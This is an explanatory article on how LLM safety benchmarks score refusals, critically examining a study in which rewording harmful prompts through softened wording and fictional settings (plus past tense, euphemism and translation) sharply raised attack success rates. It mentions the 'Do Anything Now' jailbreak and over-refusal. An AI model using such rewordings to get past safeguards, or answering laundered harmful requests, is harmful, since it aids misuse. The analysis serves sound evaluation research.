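# Rewording harmful requests and the inflation of safety benchmark scores

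## How a refusal score is made and what rewording tests

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline some requests, including requests for help with fraud or violence. To find out how well the training worked, researchers send a model a fixed list of harmful requests and count how many it declines. Many safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) report the percentage declined as the model's score. The score often drops, sometimes steeply, when researchers reword the same requests, and they disagree about what the drop shows.

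### Refusal training

A language model first learns from a huge body of text scraped from the internet, much of it objectionable. Then, in refusal training, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals (supervised fine-tuning), reward it for answers that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and sometimes train it against deliberate attacks (adversarial training). Developers cannot include every phrasing of every harmful request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) point out in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that the method therefore depends on the model generalising from a few examples of each kind of harm.

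*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a mechanism by which a model identifies a request as harmful and then refuses it. Much of the dispute over rewording is about whether the model really identifies the harm or whether some simpler process produces the refusal. Companies also put filters around their models to screen inputs and outputs, so a score taken through a public interface may reflect both the model and its filters.

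### From a list of requests to a percentage

A harmful-prompt set is a fixed collection of requests that a model is expected to refuse. The refusal rate is the share of them that it declines to answer. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues ran a typical evaluation in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They gave a model the 440 requests in *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024). A second language model, trained on 2,640 answers labelled by people, sorted the answers into fulfilments and refusals, and the researchers reported the percentage fulfilled. If the second model marks 110 of the 440 answers as fulfilments, the tested model has a fulfilment rate of 25% and a refusal rate of 75%.

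The score is a little less reliable than it looks. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Fraser and colleagues repeated the test five times on the same model and found that the scores varied enough for one unusually high or low run to change how a researcher interprets the result.

The second model in this procedure is the judge, but a judge can also be a person or a plain rule that searches the answer for stock phrases of apology. The rule takes almost no computing power, but it treats any answer without such a phrase as compliance. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built their benchmark around this problem, because an answer can avoid refusing and still be vague, incoherent or beside the point. Their judge gives a refusal zero and scores every other answer from 0 to 1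 by averaging how specific and how convincing it is. SORRY-Bench also considers substance but sorts answers into only two categories. An answer counts as a fulfilment if it supplies what the request asked for, even after an opening apology, and as a refusal if it supplies nothing, even if it opens with "Sure".

Studies of rewording more often report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests that draw an answer judged harmful. The name comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get answers that a model would otherwise refuse. Even with one attempt per request, the ASR and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%, because a reply can be neither a refusal nor harmful. If a model refuses 70 requests out of 100, gives harmful answers to 20 and rambles harmlessly in reply to the other 10, its refusal rate is 70% and its ASR is 20%.

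The number of attempts matters at least as much. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, set out the common definition: a request counts as a success if any one of up to K answers to it passes the judge. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack that works 1% of the time therefore reaches an ASR of about 60% after 90 attempts, even though the attack itself is no better. The formula is only a rough guide because real requests differ in difficulty. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion put requests to the model GPT-4o in the past tense, ASR was 57% with one attempt and 88% with 20. If every request had the same 57% chance of success on each attempt, 20 attempts would have produced harmful answers to practically all of them. Some requests evidently resist repeated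 attempts, and an ASR means little unless the number of attempts is reported with it.

### The main prompt sets

AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), is the oldest of the request sets that dominate this literature. They wrote 50 harmful instructions by hand, showed five at a time to a model without safety training, and had it produce ten more at each step. The paper gives the total as 500, but the released set has 520. They wanted the requests for testing an automated attack that adds a string of characters to a prompt, and they chose requests that most models already declined when asked directly. On 388 of these requests, sent without any attack and with one attempt each, GPT-3.5 had an ASR of 1.8% and GPT-4 had one of 8.0%. The experiment therefore started from refusal rates above 90% on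 AdvBench, which were only later used as a measure of safety.

HarmBench followed in February 2024, to make attacks and defences comparable across papers. It has 510 entries, some of which involve images, copyrighted text or long supporting documents. The 200 "standard" requests, which are short and self-contained, are the ones relevant to rewording. Mazeika and colleagues modelled them on AdvBench and on the prompts of the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition.

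StrongREJECT, from the same month, has 313 prompts for testing whether jailbreaks yield anything useful. Souly and colleagues contributed 221 new ones and took 25 from AdvBench, 35 from a collection by Shen and colleagues, and 32 from five smaller sources. They kept a prompt only if leading models refused it as worded.

In April 2024, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues released *JailbreakBench*, an open repository and leaderboard for attacks and defences. It has only 100 harmful requests, with 18 from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench and the Trojan Detection Challenge, and 55 new ones. They also compared six judges with human labels and found agreement ranging from 56% for the simple rule-based judge to 91% for the best language model.

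SORRY-Bench, also from 2024, is the only one of the five sets designed mainly to measure refusal rather than attacks. It has ten requests for each of 44 topics. Xie and colleagues drew on ten earlier sets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, but rewrote and added so much that only 26 of the 440 requests are identical to earlier ones. The topics range from violent crime to legal advice, which most models give quite freely, so a 100% refusal rate is not obviously the right target.

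Because the sets share requests, a model's scores on them are not independent. A model that refuses nearly everything in AdvBench has an advantage on JailbreakBench, where 45 of the 100 requests come from older sets. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, count more than 5,700 papers citing AdvBench, HarmBench and the main sets derived from them. Researchers still use AdvBench, the oldest set. Nguyen and colleagues ran their October 2026 experiments on 50 of its requests.

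### Five kinds of rewording

The original wording is the request as it appears in the published set. A rewording is a changed version meant to ask for the same thing. The table shows the five main kinds of rewording, using a mild example, "Write a guide to sneaking into a cinema without paying."

| Kind | What changes | The stand-in, reworded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase | Vocabulary and sentence structure | Give me instructions for getting into a film screening without buying a ticket. |
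| Past tense | An instruction becomes a question about history | How did people sneak into cinemas without paying in the 1990s? |
| Euphemism | Neutral or pleasant words replace the disapproving ones | Write a guide to enjoying a film at the cinema on an unticketed basis. |
| Hypothetical framing | The request moves into an invented setting | In a computer game set in a made-up town, how would a character get into the cinema without a ticket? |
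| Translation | The language | Écris un guide pour entrer au cinéma sans payer. |

Euphemism targets what Golchin and Wetter call triggering cues, which are words or phrases whose negative sense signals that a request is harmful. Some cues, like "sneaking" in the stand-in, are negative in themselves, while others, like "without paying", consist of ordinary words and sound bad only in context. The kinds of rewording overlap, since a past-tense question is also a paraphrase and setting a request in a game often removes its cues.

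If a model refuses because it recognises what a request is for, it should still refuse when the wording changes but the purpose doesn't. The test therefore works only if the rewording preserves the purpose, a condition known as intent preservation. The past-tense request in the table may not meet this condition, because an anecdote about teenagers and fire exits would answer it, and nobody could use the anecdote as a guide. Andriushchenko and Flammarion guard against this by having the judge compare the answer with the original request instead of the reworded one, so that a harmless piece of history should not count as a success. This helps, but it makes the result depend heavily on the judge.

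A companion test keeps the alarming vocabulary but removes the harm. A model that refuses these requests is over-refusing. JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request about running a fake charity with a request for a description of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. Some such check is necessary because a model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal rate on any set of harmful prompts, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge of their own set.

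### What "inflated" can mean

A safety score is inflated when it is higher than the model would earn on the behaviour the score is taken to measure. Critics of refusal benchmarks use "inflated" for three different faults, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

One fault is that the score falls when the requests are reworded. For example, an invented model might refuse 96 of 100 requests in the original wording, 80 as paraphrases, 55 in the past tense, 60 as euphemisms, 50 in hypothetical form and 85 in translation. Its published score would be 96%, but its average over the six versions would be 71%, and it might refuse only 40 of the requests in every version. The right number to use as the model's refusal rate depends on what the score is for. Someone worried about ordinary careless users might want the average, weighted by how often people use each wording. For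 a determined person who will try all six versions, the relevant figure is 40%.

Part of such a drop can come from how the prompts were chosen. StrongREJECT screened the original wordings for refusal by leading models but did not screen any rewordings. For the models used in the screening, refusal in the original wording starts close to 100%, so nearly any change can only lower it, even if no particular word matters. The drop would still be real, but its size would overstate how special the original wording is.

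Repetition is a separate problem. AdvBench contains many near-duplicates, prompts that ask for almost the same thing in almost the same words, and Golchin and Wetter argue that a group of these amounts to a single test of the model. If 30 of 100 prompts are versions of one request that the model always refuses, and it refuses half of the other 70, its score is 65%. Counted by distinct requests, it refuses 36 of 71, or 51%. If the model always answered the repeated request, the repetition would lower the score instead, so near-duplicates inflate a score only when they repeat a request the model readily refuses. In either case they make the result look more certain than it is, because the 100 prompts contain only 71 distinct requests.

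The most serious criticism of the refusal score is that it measures something other than recognition of harm. A model could refuse every prompt in a set because each contains an alarming word, and neither the refusal rate nor removing the near-duplicates would reveal this. A drop in the score when prompts are reworded is reason to suspect this but does not prove it, because a model might recognise the harm in a past-tense question and still answer, treating history as a legitimate subject.

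Researchers have proposed four accounts of the drop. Golchin and Wetter hold that models have learned to react to triggering cues, so a high refusal rate mostly shows keyword detection. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that refusal training works on phrasings like those in the training data but does not generalise to new ones. Other researchers maintain that refusal depends mainly on the harm in a request, and that keywords play a real but secondary part. The fourth view is that a single wording of each request is too little evidence to score a model on, whatever the reason for its refusals.

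## How explicit and repetitive the popular prompt sets are

Golchin and Wetter began their case against refusal scores by auditing the text of AdvBench and HarmBench's 200 standard requests before sending anything to a model. They concluded that the requests are worded in openly harmful language that real misusers rarely use, and that many are close copies of one another. The copying is well documented, at least in AdvBench. The blunt language is also easy to see, but there is much less evidence that real misusers rarely write this way.

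### The most frequent phrases

Golchin and Wetter pooled the two sets and drew word clouds of the 40 most frequent single words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases. They first removed punctuation, common function words and words that only instruct a model, such as "write" and "provide". A word cloud prints more frequent phrases in larger type, so it gives a rough ranking but no counts. Many of the phrases in large type are about crime, such as "steal", "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught".

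They call a triggering cue inherent if it is negative in itself, like "steal", and contextual if it sounds bad only in a harmful request, like "commit". Adding words can make a phrase more explicit. For example, "commit" becomes part of an inherent cue in "commit insider trading", and the neutral words "without", "getting" and "caught" signal wrongdoing when combined into "without getting caught".

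The contextual type is rather broad. It includes "tutorial" and "step-by-step instructions", on the grounds that such phrases trigger safeguards against dangerous information. But harmless requests, such as how to bake bread, use these phrases too, and a how-to request can hardly avoid them. The word clouds also lack a comparison text. Any list of requests for help with crime will name crimes, so judging whether the benchmarks name them too often would require a sample of real harmful requests. The clouds also mostly reflect AdvBench, which supplies 520 of the 720 pooled requests.

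*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) counts repeated terms in AdvBench. Of the 520 prompts, 24 contain the word "bomb", 19 contain "insider trading" and 17 contain "government database". If no prompt contains two of these, the three terms cover 60 prompts, or more than one in nine. Souly and colleagues also count 24 bomb prompts and describe them all as requests for bomb-making instructions, though at least one is about getting a bomb onto a plane. Lermen and colleagues, who needed a refusal test for their study of how cheaply someone can remove a model's safety training, wrote a replacement set with 783 core prompts, seven of which mention bombs.

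The repetition probably comes from how Zou and colleagues used a model to expand their 50 handwritten instructions into the full AdvBench set. At every step, they gave the model examples drawn at random from the same 50, so each would have come up about five times, and similar examples tend to produce similar output. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of people who test models with adversarial prompts, complained that many AdvBench prompts differed only superficially.

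### Measuring near-duplicates

Counting words misses prompts that repeat a request in different words, so Golchin and Wetter also compared whole prompts. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents what a text is about. Texts with similar content get similar lists. The model produces one list for each word or word fragment, and they averaged these into one per prompt.

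They then compared every prompt with every other prompt in the same set, which for AdvBench means 134,940 pairs. Their measure was cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers at matching positions in the two lists, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows that the lists represent. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. "Write a guide to sneaking into a cinema without paying" and "Write a tutorial on sneaking into a cinema without paying" should score close to 1. A request for a bread recipe should score far lower against either.

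There is no agreed similarity score above which two prompts count as the same request, so Golchin and Wetter tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.99. At each threshold, they called a prompt duplicated if at least one other prompt in the set was that similar to it or more, and unique otherwise. They then grouped the duplicated prompts. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on random samples of 520 and 200 problems from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school maths problems. The samples matched the safety sets in size because a larger set offers more chances of a close match.

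At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench prompts are unique, compared with nearly 94% of the maths sample. AdvBench has more distinct requests than the 11% suggests, since each group of duplicates contributes one. At 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench prompts have a near-identical partner, and at 0.99, where the texts are practically copies, over 11% do. HarmBench is much less repetitive. At 0.85, 16% of its prompts have a duplicate, compared with 3.5% of the maths sample.

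For their later experiments, Golchin and Wetter used a similarity threshold of 0.9 and kept one random prompt from each group. This cut AdvBench from 520 prompts to 207 but removed none of the 200 HarmBench prompts. The complaint about repetition therefore applies mostly to AdvBench.

The comparison somewhat favours GSM8K. If a maths problem in the sample of 520 has a near-duplicate in the full collection, there is only about a 6% chance that the sample includes it too, whereas the test used all of AdvBench. Maths problems are also longer than AdvBench's one-line instructions, so they have more room to differ. Many AdvBench instructions open with the same few words, which raises their similarity, and Golchin and Wetter chose their embedding model partly to limit this effect. Still, the gap between 11% and 94% is probably too wide for these differences to explain, and the count of bomb prompts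 does not depend on embeddings.

The exact figure of 207 is less reliable because embeddings reflect topic and phrasing more than purpose. Requests about building a bomb could end up in the same group as requests about planting one, and two very different phrasings of the same request could be split up.

### How repetition moves the score

Suppose a set has 100 prompts, of which 60 are versions of one intent and the other 40 each ask for something different, so the set contains 41 intents. A model that refuses all 60 versions and 20 of the other 40 prompts scores 80% by prompt, but it refuses only 21 of the 41 intents, or 51%. A second model that answers the 60 versions and refuses the other 40 prompts scores 40% by prompt and 98% by intent. Scoring by prompt therefore ranks the first model higher, even though it answers half of the 40 prompts outside the repeated intent and the second model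 answers none of them.

The general rule is short. Let d be the repeated intent's share of the prompts and M the number of intents in the set. If the model refuses the repeated request at rate g and the other prompts at rate r, then

score by prompt − score by intent = (g − r)(d − 1/M)

The second bracket is positive whenever the repeated intent has more than an equal share of the prompts, so the direction depends only on the first bracket.

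In AdvBench, repetition probably raises safety scores, because models tend to refuse requests about bombs. But it can explain only part of the high scores. Golchin and Wetter sent the 207 remaining prompts to ten models in the original wording, with one attempt each, and the mean ASR was 3.86%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no harmful answers, and Grok 4 had the highest ASR, at 17.87%.

These figures give a rough upper bound on how much the duplicates could have inflated the scores. An ASR of 3.86% is about eight harmful answers out of 207. If the models had refused all 313 discarded prompts, the ASR on the full 520 would be about 1.5%, so the duplicates could have raised the average share of prompts without a harmful answer from 96.1% to 98.5% at most. For Grok 4, the same calculation gives a rise from 82% to 93%, enough to change how safe it looks. But most of the models would score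 very high on AdvBench with or without the duplicates, so something else must explain their scores. Golchin and Wetter suspect the triggering cues, which they later removed in a separate experiment.

### Why repetition always overstates precision

The usual standard error for a refusal rate p measured on n prompts is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which assumes that each prompt is an independent test. Near-duplicates are not independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next version too. The second result therefore adds little information.

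In the extreme case, a model treats all the versions in a group alike. A set of n prompts in groups of sizes m₁, m₂ and so on then gives a score only as precise as one based on

n² / (m₁² + m₂² + …)

independent prompts. This number equals n if every group has one member and is smaller otherwise. In the invented set it is 100² / (60² + 40), or about 2.7. A score of 80% on 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 4 points. With 2.7 effective prompts, and the same 80% chance of refusal for each intent, the standard error is about 24 points, because a single decision by the model settles 60 of the 100 results.

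Real models don't always treat near-duplicate prompts alike, so each version of a request can add some information. But the effective number of prompts is still lower than the actual number as long as a model's responses to near-duplicates agree more often than its responses to unrelated prompts. If models did treat all the prompts in each AdvBench group alike, the 520 prompts would be worth at most 207 independent ones, and the error bars would need to be at least 1.6 times as wide as the usual formula gives.

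*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers seldom report error bars. It shows that 75 successful attacks on 150 prompts give a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 58%. This calculation already assumes that the prompts are independent.

The loss of precision matters most when a model passes every test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many prompts it takes to rule out a given rate of harmful answers. If a model answers harmfully 1% of the time, the chance that n independent prompts produce no harmful answers is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 prompts. Kaur concludes that AdvBench, with 520 prompts, is large enough. But the result requires approximately independent prompts, as Kaur states, and AdvBench's are not. The chance of missing the problem is about 0.5% with 520 independent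 prompts but about 12% with 207, so AdvBench doesn't meet the 5% standard.

Removing the duplicates also has a drawback. *HarmLevelBench* (2024) criticises a pruned version of AdvBench for having almost one query per topic, which makes the results more susceptible to noise. A researcher could instead keep all the versions, average the results for each intent and then average across intents. This gives each intent equal weight and lets the researcher use the extra versions to measure how much the model's response varies with wording.

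### How people word real harmful requests

Golchin and Wetter also claim that the prompts are unrealistic, because even minimally skilled bad actors rarely state their purpose so openly. The claim is plausible, and it matters because if most misusers do write prompts like those in AdvBench, a high refusal rate on the original wording is valuable even if it falls sharply when the prompts are reworded. In support, Golchin and Wetter cite work from computer security, social engineering and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but no logs of actual misuse.

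Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a misuser. Golchin and Wetter define a real-world attack as one that conceals its purpose, is carefully designed to get past filters and differs from everyday prompts. On this definition, a person who bluntly asks a chatbot for help with a fraud is not an attacker, so explicit prompts are almost bound to count as unrealistic. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) instead uses 55 direct prompts that state a surveillance task in plain language, to approximate how an ordinary user might ask. Each approach could be realistic for a different group of people.

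Logged conversations should be better evidence, but the findings are mixed. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 opening messages that people had sent to a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna in spring 2023. They labelled 7.10% of all the messages as toxic, including 1.75% that were jailbreaks. By that count, about three-quarters of the toxic messages were not jailbreaks, which suggests that most of the senders made little effort to hide what they wanted.

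On the other hand, OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages in the test portion of the data. Lin and colleagues think that toxicity in chatbot conversations is often implicit in questions that seem friendly. This supports Golchin and Wetter. But Lin and colleagues also blame a mismatch between chatbot messages and the social-media text on which detection tools are commonly trained, so the toxicity that the tool missed was not necessarily implicit.

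For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.46% of user messages as toxic, and both flagged only 3.73%. Of the messages that OpenAI's tool flagged, 88.51% were sexual, whereas AdvBench's prompts cover topics such as bombs and government databases. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, put violence and extremism at 0.79% of WildChat queries and self-harm at 0.05%. WildChat may therefore contain fewer requests like AdvBench's than its size suggests.

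WildChat does cast doubt on the idea that adversaries are careful. Many users who tried to get around ChatGPT's restrictions pasted in exact copies of jailbreak prompts circulating online. The one with the most users, "Do Anything Now", came from 531 people, and a classifier flagged about 16% of the replies to it. Copying a well-known prompt takes no skill, but it does show that the user intended to evade the safeguards. It doesn't show how the user worded the request that went with it.

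A third log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains many openly provocative prompts. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) analyses its 777,453 English conversations and reports that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. But these are evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models, so someone who types a blunt harmful request may be testing whether the model refuses, as a benchmark does.

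None of these studies settles the question, because none sorts harmful requests by how openly they state their purpose. The logs also date from 2023 and early 2024, and people may have changed how they write to chatbots since then. Automatic flagging also biases the samples. A classifier finds explicit requests more easily than disguised ones, so flagged messages will make misusers look blunter than they are.

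Beyer and colleagues suggest picking real harmful requests out of WildChat by hand. If the people picking them judged by purpose instead of vocabulary, the collection would allow a direct comparison with AdvBench. It would still miss requests from people who disguise their purpose too well for a reader to recognise.

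## The view that high refusal rates show keyword detection

Golchin and Wetter tested whether triggering cues explain the high refusal rates on the popular prompt sets. They had the prompts rewritten without the cues and counted how many harmful answers the models gave. They argue that if refusals disappear when the alarming words are removed but the intent is kept, the words were causing the refusals.

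### The experiment

The April 2026 version uses 207 prompts from AdvBench, 200 from HarmBench and 288 from StrongREJECT. Golchin and Wetter sent them to ten models from developers including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta. Some are available only through their developers' services, while others are free to download.

Golchin and Wetter call their rewriting procedure "intent laundering". They wrote a few examples by hand, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then rewrote every prompt in the same way. The procedure softens the wording and moves the request out of its real-world setting. For the stand-in request about the cinema, a rewrite might ask how a character in an invented town could enjoy a film on an unticketed basis.

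An answer to such a prompt could be harmless fiction, so Golchin and Wetter counted an answer as a success only if the judge found it both unsafe and practical. The judge, again GPT-5.1, rated safety and practicality separately on five-point scales, and an answer had to reach one of the three most serious grades on both. They also gave the judge a short phrase stating what the original prompt had asked for, so that it would give a safer rating to answers that had drifted from that purpose.

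A single rewrite raised the mean attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench from 3.86% to 87.54%. StrongREJECT showed a similar rise, from 3.54% to 88.06%, while the rise on HarmBench was smaller, from 10.55% to 79.10%. On AdvBench, the average model gave harmful answers to about 181 of the 207 rewrites. The table gives the ASR for five of the models, with one attempt per prompt.

| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, rewritten | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, rewritten |
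| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.93% | 82.61% | 11.00% | 78.50% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.42% | 79.71% | 8.50% | 70.50% |
| GPT-4o | 0.00% | 81.18% | 0.50% | 89.00% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.14% | 91.79% | 14.00% | 80.50% |
| Grok 4 | 17.87% | 90.82% | 36.00% | 80.00% |
| Mean of all ten models | 3.86% | 87.54% | 10.55% | 79.10% |

With repeated attempts, the ASR reached between 90% and 100%, depending on the model and the prompt set.

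### What speaks for the keyword reading

The increase is far too large to be chance. With 200 prompts, the standard error of a model's ASR is at most about 3.5 points, and the smallest increase in the table is 44 points. The increase also appears in every model that Golchin and Wetter tested, although the developers trained them separately and presumably in different ways. The rewriting examples came from AdvBench and HarmBench, but the procedure worked just as well on StrongREJECT, so it doesn't depend on quirks of those two datasets.

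The HarmBench results are a particular problem for using refusal scores to compare models. With the original wording, GPT-4o looks like the safest model in the table by a wide margin, with one harmful answer to 200 prompts. After the rewrite, it has the highest ASR of the five. Grok 4 looks by far the least safe with the original wording but ends up close to Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3. If the original score measured how well a model recognises harm, one would expect rewording to change the ranking less. The AdvBench ranking is somewhat more stable, with Grok 4 and Llama 3.3 having the highest ASRs both before and after the rewrite.

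Something similar happened when Golchin and Wetter enlarged the experiment. Their first version, from February 2026, covered seven models, with mean ASRs in the original wording of 5.38% on AdvBench and 13.79% on HarmBench. If the results for those seven stayed the same, the three models added in April must have averaged about 0.3% and 3%, which would make them look much safer. But their averages after the rewrite work out at about 89% and 77%, practically the same as for the first seven.

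These results are good evidence that a model's refusal rate on the published wording is a poor guide to how it responds to at least one rewording of the same requests. That conclusion doesn't depend on why the models refused the originals. More evidence is needed to show that they refused because they detected keywords.

### Two changes at once

The rewrites change the words and the setting together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes to the increase. To separate them, a researcher would need four versions of each prompt: the original, one with only the words softened, one with only the setting changed to an invented one, and one with both changes. Golchin and Wetter ran only the first and last. Neither their main results nor their appendices include a control rewrite that keeps the cues.

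The published results don't show how much of the roughly 84-point gap on AdvBench comes from softening the words and how much from inventing a setting. If softened words alone gave an ASR of 15% and an invented setting alone gave 75%, the models would mostly be reacting to the setting, and keyword detection would explain little of the gap. If the two numbers were swapped, keyword detection would explain nearly all of it. The results fit both cases equally well. They could also fit a third case, in which neither change does much alone because a model refuses if it detects either the blunt words or the real setting. Experiments that change only the words are much better evidence on this point, and other researchers have run some.

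Another useful control would have been to have GPT-5.1 paraphrase the originals while keeping their cues and setting. The rewrites printed in the paper are much longer than the one-line originals, and length alone might affect refusal. AdvBench has also been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models to refuse those exact sentences. If so, any thorough rewording could lower the refusal rate, whether or not it removed the cues.

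Golchin and Wetter would probably answer that they changed only the triggering cues. They count real people and institutions in a harmful request as cues, and give "charity" as an example. On this definition, moving a request into a game is just another way of removing cues.

But this definition of a cue makes the conclusion almost automatic. A model can recognise harm only from the text, so if everything in the text that points to real harm is a cue, even a model that recognised harm perfectly would rely on cues. The word "charity", for example, is hardly alarming, but it matters in a request about fraud because a real charity would lose money. "Keyword detection" is an interesting criticism only if it means that models react more to how alarming a word sounds than to what the request would lead to. Removing real people and places from a request doesn't test that.

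### Whether the intent stays

The other premise of the argument is that the rewrites preserve the intent. Golchin and Wetter relied on the judge to give a safer rating to any answer that no longer served the original purpose, rather than having people compare the rewrites with the originals. This checks whether somebody with the original purpose could use the answer, but not whether the rewritten request still looks like a request from such a person.

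The difference matters because many kinds of people can send the same text. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 people who send a blunt request intend to do harm, while only 50 of every 1,000 who send the version set in a game do, and the other 950 are writing games. A model that weighed the likely harm against the likely benefit might refuse the blunt version and answer the game version. It would be responding to good evidence about who is asking, even though the 50 could misuse its answer.

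Golchin and Wetter have the fair reply that a practical answer helps a misuser no matter how many game writers ask for the same thing. That seems right for instructions that could kill many people, which a model should refuse even if very few of the senders are dangerous. It seems much too strict for the cinema request. HarmBench and AdvBench contain requests of very different severity, and a single ASR averages over all of them. So part of the disagreement is about what a model ought to refuse, which can't be settled by counting answers.

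If alarming words are enough to produce a refusal, as the keyword reading holds, models should often refuse harmless requests that contain them. Golchin and Wetter didn't test this, since their experiment has no harmless prompts. They do mention that Claude Sonnet 3.7 has a reputation for over-refusal, which fits their view. But Claude has the lowest ASR in the table on both sets after the rewrite, so its caution isn't entirely a reaction to the cues that the rewriting removed.

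Another problem is that Golchin and Wetter ran Gemini 3 Pro at low reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in its standard mode and Grok 4 in a fast version without reasoning, so these models reasoned little or not at all before answering. Golchin and Wetter argue that the task doesn't require advanced reasoning. That may be true of answering a request set in a game, but recognizing how the answer could be used outside the game plausibly does require it. Some developers now train models to reason about safety before answering, and Golchin and Wetter cite this work. The same models might have refused more of the rewrites at higher reasoning settings, though Golchin and Wetter also cite research showing that attackers can exploit reasoning.

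### How far to trust the judge

GPT-5.1 wrote the rewrites and also judged the answers to them. This is less of a concern because the judge was given the answer and the phrase stating the original purpose, but not the rewrite, and because GPT-5.1 was not among the ten tested models, so it never graded its own answers. Still, another model might have rewritten the requests or judged harm differently, which could have changed the figures.

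Golchin and Wetter also scored the originals and the rewrites by different criteria. For answers to the originals, the judge rated only safety, without the phrase stating the purpose. For answers to the rewrites, it rated safety relative to that purpose, allowing for how somebody might adapt fictional content for real misuse, and also rated practicality. The change probably makes little difference to the originals, because a plain refusal is safe by any standard. It makes more difference to the rewrites, where the practicality requirement can only lower the ASR but the allowance for adaptation can raise it.

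The practicality requirement removed almost nothing. In the February version, the judge rated 87.58% of the answers to AdvBench rewrites as unsafe, and 86.79% as both unsafe and practical. Golchin and Wetter take this as a sign that the answers lose little of their usefulness in the invented setting. Another explanation is that the bar for practicality was low. The lowest passing grade covers answers that take noticeable effort to interpret and are not immediately usable, as long as they have clear conceptual value. The judge must also consider every way somebody could adapt the content. Given such broad instructions, it would help to know how often the judge flags answers to innocent questions about games, but the experiment did not test this.

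An appendix compares the judge's ratings with those of three experts on a random sample of 100 answers. The judge agreed with the majority of the experts on 90% of the answers for safety (95% confidence interval 83% to 95%) and 94% for practicality (89% to 98%). Pairs of experts agreed with each other less often, on average 82% of the time for safety and 77.33% for practicality. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as a human rater.

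That comparison flatters the judge, because the majority of three people is steadier than any one of them. When three people choose between two categories, they are either unanimous or split two against one, and in a split only one of the three possible pairs agrees. If u is the share of unanimous answers, then

average agreement between two experts = u + (1 − u)/3

An average of 82% means the experts were unanimous on 73 of the 100 answers, and 77.33% means they were unanimous on 66. When they split, two of the three are in the majority, so the average expert matched the majority about 91% of the time for safety and 89% for practicality. By this measure, the judge is about as good as one expert on safety and slightly better on practicality, even though each expert's own vote counts toward the majority.

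The experts could not agree on whether the content was practical in the real world for about a third of the answers. The claim that rewording preserves intent depends largely on this question.

High agreement is also easy to get when nearly all the answers belong in one category. If the experts called 90 of the 100 answers unsafe, a judge that called everything unsafe would have matched them 90% of the time. Golchin and Wetter say that one category dominated, and that this is why they didn't use a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Their percentages therefore don't show that the judge can tell a harmless answer from a harmful one.

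The rates of agreement between the judge and the experts limit how much of the increase could be judging error. Suppose the sample is typical, every disagreement was a false alarm by the judge, and no answer was a false alarm on both scales. The judge would then have wrongly counted 16 answers in every 100 as successful attacks. Taking 16 points off the AdvBench result leaves an ASR of about 72%. With the least favourable ends of both confidence intervals, the deduction is 28 points, which leaves about 60%. Both figures are many times the 3.86% for the originals, so a large increase would remain even if the judge were fairly inaccurate, provided the experts' own standard of harm was reasonable.

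An independent replication would be better than such estimates, but there doesn't seem to be one yet, nor a published reply from other researchers. Golchin and Wetter work at Labelbox, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations. In *The AI safety illusion*, an article on the company's website, Golchin (2026) promotes the procedure as a tool for diagnosis and red teaming. Labelbox stands to gain if developers decide that the public prompt sets are inadequate. This makes an outside check more valuable, but it is no reason to dismiss the results. The missing control would need only 695 more rewrites and another round of answers.

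### The claim about developers' own tests and training

Golchin and Wetter also argue that developers' internal safety tests, and the training that makes models refuse, probably rely too much on the same cues as the public prompt sets. They note that they developed the rewriting method using only public prompts, yet it succeeded against every model, whoever built it. They add that developers' own reports, like the public benchmark scores, indicated that the models were reasonably safe, and that the results after rewriting contradict this.

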